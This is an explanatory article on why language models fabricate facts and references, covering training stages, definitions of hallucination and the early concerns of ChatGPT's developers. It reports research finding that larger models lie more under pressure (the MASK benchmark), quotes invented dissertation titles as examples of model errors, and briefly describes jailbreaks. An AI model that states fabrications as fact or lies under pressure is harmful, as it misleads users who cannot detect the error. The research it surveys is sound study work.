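# Why early chatbot developers worried about factuality, and how language models fabricate data and references

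## How does a chatbot produce text, and what counts as a fabrication?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its later rivals run on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes what text is likely to come next. These programs answer many questions well, but they also produce false statements that sound right. Some of these statements describe things that do not exist, such as an article nobody wrote or a measurement nobody took. In the post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the program's limitations.

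### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The network receives each token as a number from a fixed list, not as letters.

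The model takes the text so far, which engineers call the context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). In the textbook's worked example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples one token, which means it picks at random according to these probabilities, so it chooses "all" in about 44 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature controls how readily the program picks less probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

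Because of the sampling, the same question can get different answers, and an answer need not exist before the program writes it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks it to name the object. The chatbot names one that fits all its replies. If the user has the program generate the last reply again, it will sometimes name a quite different object that fits equally well. The program produced each reply to agree with the text before it, without having chosen an object at the start.

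A model can draw facts only from its weights and its context. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the network, and they hold whatever it has absorbed from its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The model cannot look up a page of that text in its weights. The context contains the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and usually some standing instructions from the developer. Many current chatbots add retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a search engine or database and places them in the context before the model answers. Without retrieval, the model has no other source to check a sentence against.

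The weights also stop changing when training stops. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose developers froze its weights before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. Without web access or today's date, the model will name France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion. If a user types in the news, the model can use it for the rest of that conversation but not in the next one.

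### The stages of training

Developers set the weights in stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The training signal is what the writer of the text wrote. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that these sentences have no "true/false" labels. A model can still learn a lot this way, since it is hard to predict the word after "The square root of 4 is" without knowing the answer.

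The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. In an early example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model replies with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This reply would make sense as the next item in a list of homework tasks.

The later training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training. It usually starts with behaviour cloning, also called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers written by people or by another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Training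 still ran token by token, but the target was now the contractor's reply, so the model learned from what a capable person would write in response. For ChatGPT itself, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards answers of the kind that human raters preferred. For InstructGPT it had two steps:

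- The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer.
- The language model then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, which carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to raise the score.

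The signal at this point estimates relative preference, so an answer only has to be preferred to the alternative. Jurafsky and Martin show a pair from a published set of ratings in which the user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruits. The preferred answer first admits doubt, then falsely claims that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies", while the competing answer was just "Yes".

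Developers have since added another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. It is the only one of these training signals that depends directly on whether an answer is right, and it applies only to answers that can be checked automatically.

### Factuality, hallucination and fabrication

Factuality means that a statement agrees with the facts. OpenAI defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a language model generates. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something specific: a reference, a quotation, a figure, or an action that the model claims to have taken. For example, a chatbot that credits a real novel to the wrong novelist is hallucinating, while one that cites a nonexistent novel is also fabricating.

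*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, gives an example involving its first author, Adam Kalai. In May 2025, the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web.

| Model | Title it gave | University and year it gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
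| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |

All three titles and all three years are wrong. Each title could belong to a real thesis in Kalai's field, and nothing in the wording would make a reader suspicious unless they already knew the answer. This kind of error is extrinsic, meaning that the user's question neither supports nor contradicts the reply. A reader can detect it only by checking the reply against something outside the conversation.

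An intrinsic error contradicts the text that the user supplied. The same researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, a question that can be answered from its own text. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other chatbots did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The error comes partly from tokenization, since the model receives the word as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. A search engine would have helped little, because the models were not missing a fact. In the dissertation question, the missing fact was the title, and writing out intermediate steps would not produce a title that the weights do not hold.

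Researchers do not all classify hallucinations the same way. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from work on tasks such as summarising and translating, which always have a source text. By the older definitions in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), an intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the source, and an extrinsic one is a claim that neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify. Because a chatbot often has no source text, the survey proposed dividing chatbot hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness to the user's instructions and material.

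Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, go further and remove factuality from the definition. They count an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data (extrinsic) or with the input (intrinsic), whether or not it is true. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 says, in late 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The statement is out of date and therefore false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the games were in fact held there. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality in this way.

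This definition is useful in practice because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Newer information corrects the Tokyo answer, while a model that invents a bookshop needs to decline the question. But outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume for part of their test that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia. A user with a wrong answer cannot apply the definition at all, so it is better to keep the plainer one for most purposes. The choice hardly matters for the invented dissertation titles. As Kalai and colleagues note, training text that is entirely true cannot support a false statement, so the same errors count under both definitions when the text is accurate.

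A chatbot can also avoid the error by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI sorts replies to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. Whether a model could abstain at the right moments depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely the probability it assigns to an answer matches how often such answers are right. A weather forecaster's predictions, for example, are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, even though she could not have said which of those days would stay dry.

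### Lies, copied errors and fiction

Not every false statement is a hallucination, and people often describe fabrications as lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of lying, which is to state what one believes to be false with the intent that someone else accept it as true. Because it is debatable whether a language model believes anything, the paper defines a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. The researchers then ask the model about the same matter in a prompt that pressures it to mislead, such as a request for a press statement, and count a lie if the two answers differ. An ordinary error is a belief that differs from the truth.

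Across 27 models, the amount of training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so the larger models made fewer mistakes but, if anything, lied more under pressure. By this test, the dissertation titles were not lies, because the question was already neutral and there is no sign that any of the three models would have given the true title in other circumstances. The distinction between lies and hallucinations is less clear in general usage. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes hallucinations as often "honest mistakes", but adds that the word has no agreed definition and that lies could be counted as a type of hallucination.

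Copied errors have a different origin. Many people have written the mistake down, and the model reproduces it. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the model's training text. The paper predicted that larger models would make more of these errors because they fit human writing more closely, including its mistakes. Early results supported this, but Ren and colleagues report that the trend has since reversed in still larger models.

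Shanahan and colleagues suggest distinguishing a stored error from an invention by generating the answer many times. If the weights contain the wrong fact, the replies will keep much the same meaning, but if the model is making something up, they will vary widely. Kalai and colleagues saw the second pattern when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. The test can fail when one invented answer is far more probable than the alternatives, because sampling will then return it repeatedly.

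An invention counts as a fabrication if the reply presents it as fact, though the same words could appear in fiction. An invented thesis title does no harm in a novel, and Kalai and colleagues exempt falsehoods that a user has asked for. OpenAI's launch post includes an example of each, in two replies to a user who asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he came in 2015 and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, proposed to pretend otherwise, and then described what might have surprised him.

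Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination" for this behavior. In people it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing when it writes a thesis title, as Kalai and colleagues concede in their opening lines. Some critics object that the word makes software sound human, and others that it makes errors sound like charming quirks. "Confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling gaps in memory without intent to deceive, fits better, though it also describes something human minds do. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot literally make a good-faith error or deceive deliberately, and that of the ordinary human ways of saying something false, only "making things up" applies to it directly. But "hallucination" remains the common term, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense in 2023.

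## Why did the first chatbot developers put factuality among their main concerns?

Three months after ChatGPT's release, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of its developers for the MIT Technology Review article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder listed first in the launch post's credits, told Heaven, "Our biggest concern was around factuality, because the model likes to fabricate things."

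OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Schulman said that InstructGPT and other large language models were already available, so he and his colleagues thought ChatGPT only had to be better than those on factuality and other safety matters. Before the launch they ran what he called limited evaluations, in which it seemed "a bit more factual and safe". People who had tried earlier versions for a few months also liked it, and he did not think a developer could wait for a perfect system.

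This was a low bar, because a program can be slightly more factual than InstructGPT and still invent a great deal, and the launch post gives no figures from the evaluations. The comparison also didn't account for ChatGPT's wider audience. OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers, who built them into their own products, while anyone could use ChatGPT on a free web page. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the older models also produced all the unwanted outputs her colleagues found, so the risk felt acceptable for a "research preview". Hardly anyone at the company expected a large audience. In an account of the launch that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would try the program in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.

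The launch post is better evidence of what worried the developers in November 2022, because they wrote it before the public had reacted. OpenAI listed five limitations of the program, starting with false but plausible answers, for which it gave three reasons why they are hard to fix, and ending with harmful or biased answers. The order of a list proves little by itself, but this order is consistent with what Schulman said later.

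### The concern before ChatGPT

Fabrication was a failure by the developers' own standards, whether or not it hurt anyone. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, and by 2022 many of them described their goal as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI adopted these aims for InstructGPT and took "honest" to mean that a model should not fabricate information or mislead the user. It kept these aims for ChatGPT, which Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, told Heaven the developers wanted to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic. Agarwal recalled that the human raters used truthfulness as one of their criteria.

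*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging AI systems by truthfulness, which it defined as asserting only what is true, rather than by honesty, which it defined as asserting only what the system believes. The paper argued for truthfulness because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first deciding what it means for a program to believe something. It also pointed out that if training rewards a false statement, a system could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it.

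No system can be right every time, so Evans and colleagues suggested that AI systems should at least avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Under this standard, a wrong answer to a question that had misled everyone might be excusable, but an invented reference would not be if a model of the time could have detected that it was probably wrong.

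One of the paper's eight authors worked at OpenAI, and so did one of the three people who wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Two of those three, Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton, were later credited in the ChatGPT launch post. *TruthfulQA* tested several models on 817 questions, and the best, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of them. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question managed 94%. The result exaggerates how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the questions to elicit false answers from it and discarded many that it reliably answered correctly. But some of its errors could have hurt people, such as the claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

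Lin, Hilton and their coauthor Owain Evans gave three reasons for measuring this. Users might believe false answers or lose trust in the technology. People could use a model that wrote fluent falsehoods for fraud or disinformation. Organisations in fields that require high accuracy, such as medicine and law, might refuse to use a model even if it had the relevant knowledge, because nobody could show that it was reliable. Fabrication was therefore also a commercial problem for a company that hoped to sell its models.

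Google had the same concern about LaMDA, a family of language models for conversation. The research paper, *LaMDA* (2022), describes how human raters judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. A trivial program with only two replies, "I don't know" for questions and "Ok" for everything else, gets 70% for sensibleness, and the other two ratings penalise bland replies of this kind. None of the three depends on whether a reply is true, however, and an invented detail can be sensible, specific and interesting all at once. Google's researchers therefore added a fourth measure, groundedness:

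groundedness = (replies whose claims about the world have support in authoritative sources) ÷ (all replies that make claims about the world)

A reply such as "That's a great idea" makes no claim about the world and does not count either way. After the researchers trained LaMDA to consult a search tool, its groundedness reached 73.2%, which left about a quarter of its factual replies without support in a known source. People with access to the same tool did much better. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) note in *LaMDA*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, that the researchers had made the test questions especially difficult, so the figure is not an everyday error rate. Groundedness is not quite the same as truth, because a source can be wrong, but a reader can look up the source and judge it.

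### Errors that readers cannot see

One of LaMDA's developers asked it what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. Its first draft, written before any search, praised her later work and said she was among the artists who inspired Joan Miró. *LaMDA* points out that this looks plausible until someone checks a reference book. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Like the invented dissertation titles, the sentence gives no sign of the error. Readers who know both careers will notice it, but they are unlikely to need the chatbot's answer.

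In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised that it could summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users found that it also produced false statements in the style of a scientific paper, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, as VentureBeat recounts.

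In The Conversation, a group of researchers described asking Galactica to explain technical concepts from their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. They concluded that if users have to be experts to check an explanation, the program is useless for explaining things to anyone else. At best, it saves some typing for people who already know the subject. The same applies to any chatbot offered as a source of knowledge.

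A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because its developers had trained it on scientific literature. The article gives no figures for this comparison. She blamed the trouble on the gap between a research project and the finished product that people expected. If she was right, a lower error rate did not help much once people thought they could write papers with the program.

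The Decoder's launch report, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, noted that ChatGPT had the same fault that had led researchers to protest against Galactica. The public was far more forgiving of ChatGPT. OpenAI had described the weakness in its launch post and had not offered ChatGPT as an authority on science.

### Fluency and trust

People usually judge a stranger's reliability partly by how well they speak. This works reasonably well because someone who can discuss a subject fluently and in detail has usually studied it. It fails with a language model, which writes equally smooth prose whether or not it has learned the fact. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do*, published in January 2023, gave the example of ChatGPT confidently stating that it takes nine women one month to make a baby. ChatGPT also could not tell users where its information came from, so they had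 no easy way to check it. One expert estimated that it made things up 15–20% of the time, but no published test supported that figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. The card warns of overreliance, which means trusting a model more than its accuracy justifies. It adds that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users see that it is right about subjects they know and then believe it about subjects they do not.

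A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose one program is wrong in half its answers and another in one answer out of 50. Users of the first program check nearly everything, while users of the second have stopped checking. The second program then misleads its users in 2% of answers, and the first misleads its users less often only if they catch more than 96% of its errors. So a large gain in accuracy will usually reduce the number of false beliefs, even if people become careless. But the calculation treats all questions alike, and people may ask a program they trust more serious questions, such as whether two medicines are safe together. Small gains are also less reassuring. On OpenAI's own factual tests, which it designed to be difficult, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model, but it still made many errors that a trusting user could miss.

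Distrust also does harm. Evans and colleagues argued that people who cannot tell a program's true statements from its false ones can protect themselves only by disbelieving both. A chatbot that invents one reference in ten therefore makes the nine real ones less useful too, since the reader has to check them all. OpenAI worried about a similar effect on society as a whole. Large amounts of false text, whether from propaganda or hallucination, could make people doubt all information, which would help anyone who wants to dismiss a true report as fake.

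### One program, millions of readers

A chatbot that makes up facts can mislead far more people than a person can, and Evans and colleagues feared that one system could tell personalised lies to millions. They worried most about falsehoods that a system selects because they are effective, such as claims that help sell a product. That argument applies less strongly to a fabricated thesis title, which does not serve anyone's interest in this way, but their point about accountability still applies. Laws against lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and an employee who lies for a company may be personally liable. Neither deterrent works on a program, and it is unclear who should answer for its mistakes.

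The first signs of trouble at scale were ordinary errors. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned answers written with ChatGPT because so many plausible but wrong ones had overwhelmed the site. The technology news site CNET had to correct many of its AI-produced articles. In both cases, writing had become much faster than checking. ChatGPT could produce an answer in about a second, but a volunteer still had to read the code and perhaps run it to find out whether it worked.

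In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of investors that chatbots were "impressive but not robust". He said that the first demonstration looks ready for use, but a person who has seen a hundred of them sees the weaknesses. ChatGPT also had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, so even one false answer per user each month would have meant 100 million false answers a month.

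### The higher stakes of search

In early 2023, companies began to put chatbots into search engines, where people expect correct results. Agarwal told Heaven that a model for search has to behave very differently from a playful chatbot, and that for Google and Microsoft "even one thing not being factual became such a big issue".

She was probably thinking of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT. Google announced it on 6 February 2023 and posted a short advertisement on Twitter that called it "a launchpad for curiosity" (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). In the advertisement, a user asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. But the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so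 in 2004, years before the Webb telescope was launched. Presumably nobody at Google who approved the advertisement noticed the error, which illustrates how hard such errors are to see.

Coulter and Bensinger (2023) reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that Wednesday, as its shares fell by as much as 9%. They were writing for Reuters, which first pointed out the mistake. Investors had other reasons to sell, although people often attribute the whole loss to the chatbot's false sentence. Google had held a disappointing event that morning, without saying how or when it would add the chatbot to its main search service. A day earlier, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's functions built in. Search brought in about 60% of Google's revenue,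 according to Kahn, so the fall mostly reflects a fear that Google was losing ground in its main business, which the mistake made more credible.

Google replied that it would make sure Bard's answers met a high standard of "quality, safety and groundedness", the same three objectives it had set for LaMDA a year before. Google had already measured the problem and trained a model to reduce it when it published a false answer in Bard's first advertisement.

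These events help explain why factuality was so prominent by the time Schulman gave his interview, less than a month after the Bard affair. They cannot explain why OpenAI was worried about it in November 2022, when it regarded ChatGPT as a research preview.

### Compared with bias, toxicity and jailbreaks

Schulman was speaking after the event, and three months of public complaints about invented facts may have coloured his memory. In other statements, developers put different risks first. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company's biggest fear about GPT-3, its 2020 model, had been political disinformation. The most common malicious use turned out to be advertising spam. The fear of disinformation also concerned false statements, but ones that a person deliberately asks for, so even a model that never made a mistake could write them.

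In 2021, Google ranked factuality below its AI Principles. Google's *LaMDA*, the post that introduced the program to the public, said the company cared "a lot about factuality" but that the most important question was whether its technology followed those principles. It listed bias, hateful speech and misleading information among the risks Google most wanted to reduce. The data Google later collected to train LaMDA was more balanced, and the paper *LaMDA* reports about 8,000 conversations labelled for safety and 5,000 for groundedness. Google was slow to release LaMDA, according to Kahn, because it feared for its reputation if people misused the program.

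At OpenAI, too, harmful output took up much of the developers' time after the launch. Agarwal told Heaven that in the following weeks she and her colleagues went through the worst examples users had found. Many were jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into producing something its developers trained it to refuse. She also called the model "still very biased", and Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would care about its politics. Much of the outside attention was also on harmful output. Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, described every release of a corporate chatbot as a game of cat and mouse in which the company tries to stop the program from saying offensive things and journalists try to make it say them.

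OpenAI also had better tools against offensive text. The launch post describes a separate filter that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content, but it mentions no such filter for false statements. One would have been much harder to build, because a program can often recognise a slur or a request for bomb-making instructions from the words alone but can't tell a false thesis title from a true one that way.

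The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in the same month as Schulman's interview, covers both concerns prominently. In the section on limitations, OpenAI wrote that "most importantly" the model was still not fully reliable, because it hallucinated facts and made reasoning errors. The section on risks mainly covers harmful requests. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behavior in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

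This division makes sense if the two faults affect different people. Agarwal pointed out that users had to try "convoluted methods" to make ChatGPT say something terrible, so most would never see it happen. But anyone asking an innocent question could get an invented fact and might never find out it was false. Fabrication is therefore the more common fault in ordinary use, though a successful jailbreak could do far more damage in a single case. A developer could reasonably call fabrication its biggest concern about the product and still spend more effort on preventing jailbreaks.

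Factuality and safety can even conflict. The experts who tested GPT-4 found that hallucinations made it less effective for propaganda where reliability mattered, and less useful for attacks on computer systems. Some of its answers about weapons contained errors that could have sabotaged anyone who followed them. A more factual model is safer for a student or a patient but more helpful to someone with bad intentions, which is one reason developers could not treat factuality as the whole of safety.

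The concern was also not strong enough to delay the release or change how OpenAI prepared for it. Heaven reports that the developers did nothing different from earlier launches, because they thought the standard they had set for previous models was sufficient. The account that Willison quotes says many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. But factuality was among the first things OpenAI worked on afterwards. The Pragmatic Engineer's timeline of ChatGPT's first year lists updates to factuality in January 2023, two months after the release and before the Bard advertisement made the subject front-page news.

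## How does predicting the next word produce an invented fact?

### One month each for two people

The following example and its probabilities are made up. A user asks a chatbot without web access which month Marie Curie was born in, and then asks the same about Edith Marlow, an imaginary botanist whom the training text mentions only in passing. In both cases the chatbot has already written "She was born in", and the next token has to be a month.

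For Curie, the model gives "November" a probability of 98%, because many pages in its training text list that month. For Marlow, the only relevant information it has is that people are born all year round, so it gives "June" 9% and each of the other eleven months about 8.3%.

The program then samples one token. For Curie, it will almost certainly pick "November". For Marlow, it still has to pick something, say "June". "She was born in November" and "She was born in June" have the same grammar and tone, and the reply includes only the chosen token, so the user can't see the difference between 98% and 9%. If the user also wants the day, the program picks one of about 30 numbers in the same way. The full date then has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the figure Kalai and colleagues give for guessing a birthday.

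The program could have begun its reply with "I don't know", but it has already written "She was born in". Text that begins that way rarely goes on to admit that the writer doesn't know, so the program is unlikely to do so either.

### Form before content

The sentence about Marlow is flawless except for its content. Models learn form more easily than content because form repeats. The training text contains millions of dates of birth, nearly all written in one of a few ways, while the birth month of an obscure botanist may appear once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues point out that spelling mistakes and unmatched brackets disappear as models grow, because spelling and bracket matching follow consistent rules. They compare facts that follow no such rules to a pet's birthday. A program can learn from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell an animal's birthday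 from its picture, however many photographs it is given.

Earlier experiments fit this account. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text. Models that learn by filling in missing words also learn facts more slowly than syntax. However, models learn some facts much as they learn syntax. Small models learn that robins can fly before they learn which birds cannot, presumably because most sentences about birds suggest that birds fly.

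Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, watched this happen in a small model trained on artificial biographies. Each imaginary person had a name and six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthdate, a birthplace and an employer, so the model could not work out any of them from the others. Learning went through three phases:

- The model quickly learned the general spread of values, such as which birthdates and cities occur and how often. It could now write a believable biography of anyone.
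- Its performance then stopped improving, at the level of an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual. The more people there were in the data, the longer this lasted.
- Finally it began to connect particular people with their own attributes.

During the second phase, the model treated everyone the way the model in the constructed example treats Marlow. As soon as it then started to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also became overconfident about people who were not in it, and gave wrong values too much probability. It was still less confident about them than about the people it had trained on. A real model may therefore put 40% on "June" for no good reason, where the model in the constructed example puts about 8% on each month. The experiment used a network with only 44 million weights outside its word list, so it shows that the effect can arise in ordinary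 training but not how large it is in a commercial chatbot.

### Why "I don't know" costs more than a guess

Pretraining penalises the model at every token by a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" to show how training a model to predict the next word affects factuality. He was born in Paris. A model that almost always continued with "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be correct, but it would suffer an enormous loss whenever the training text answered in other words. A model that spread its probability over many phrasings and many places, even Antarctica, would probably have a much lower loss, because it would give at least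 some probability to whatever the text said. Tian and colleagues call this "smearing".

The arithmetic is easy to check for Edith Marlow. Suppose the training text always names a month and each month is equally likely. The model has three options, among others:

| How the model divides its probability | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1/12 on each month | 2.48 |
| 89% on one month, 1% on each of the others | 4.23 |
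| 90% on "I don't know", the rest spread evenly over the months | 4.79 |

Training penalizes the model heavily for being confident in a single month, because that month is usually wrong. It penalizes the model even more for predicting an admission of ignorance, because in this example the text never contains one. People who don't know when a botanist was born rarely publish a page saying so. They leave the date out, and the model learns from the pages that include one.

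The argument has limits, because web text does contain "I don't know", for instance in interviews and forums, and a model will learn to produce it in similar contexts. Spreading probability over twelve months is also a good description of ignorance. The program can make a false statement only when it picks one month and prints it as an answer. So the training objective explains why a specific guess is available, but a developer could in principle still have the program check the spread before it replies. Kalai and colleagues have since proved that some errors follow from fitting the training text well.

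### How one error leads to the next

Once "June" is in the context, the model processes it like any other text. If the user asks for a short biography, the next sentence might describe a summer christening, because the most probable continuation of a sentence usually agrees with it, whether or not the sentence is true.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

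- Is this number prime? All the numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one particular city to another? The right answer was again always no.

The researchers chose questions that a model cannot reliably answer in a single step, since the network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. But both programs nearly always answered immediately, with "Yes" or "No" as the first token in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, and both programs gave an explanation for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually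 9685.

Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87.03%. For example, when asked only whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said it is not. So the models had produced many of these falsehoods because they fit the "No" already written, even though their weights held the correct information.

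The accuracy figures are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. Every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to say "No" to hard questions about primes would fail nearly all of them. The recognition figures may be a little too high, because the correct reply to a question about a false claim was normally "no", and a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well without checking anything.

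Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated the errors about senators and reduced error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained snowballed claims in about 95% of cases.

### Snowballing in reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models avoid the immediate "Yes" or "No" that led to errors in 2023, but they also write far more text, which creates more chances for an early mistake.

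The most encouraging result comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total over many turns, with all the numbers supplied, and rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, even very large ones like DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. But Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did no worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning showed no sign of referring back to those answers.

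Wrong text lowers a model's accuracy more when the model has to read it closely. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and told them to check the attempts before solving it afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% after a single wrong draft, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8% and GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1%, though GPT-5 lost about six points on two other sets. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Cheng and colleagues used only problems that good models sometimes fail, so the losses on easier problems are probably smaller.

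Neither experiment tested recall of facts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the 2023 design in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. They gave 2,500 problems to two versions of a small Qwen3 model, one of them a reasoning model, and used a much larger model to find the faulty step in each failed solution. When they asked about the false claim in a separate question, the small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucination cases. This matches Zhang and colleagues' finding, but it depends on the larger model's judgement of where each solution went wrong.

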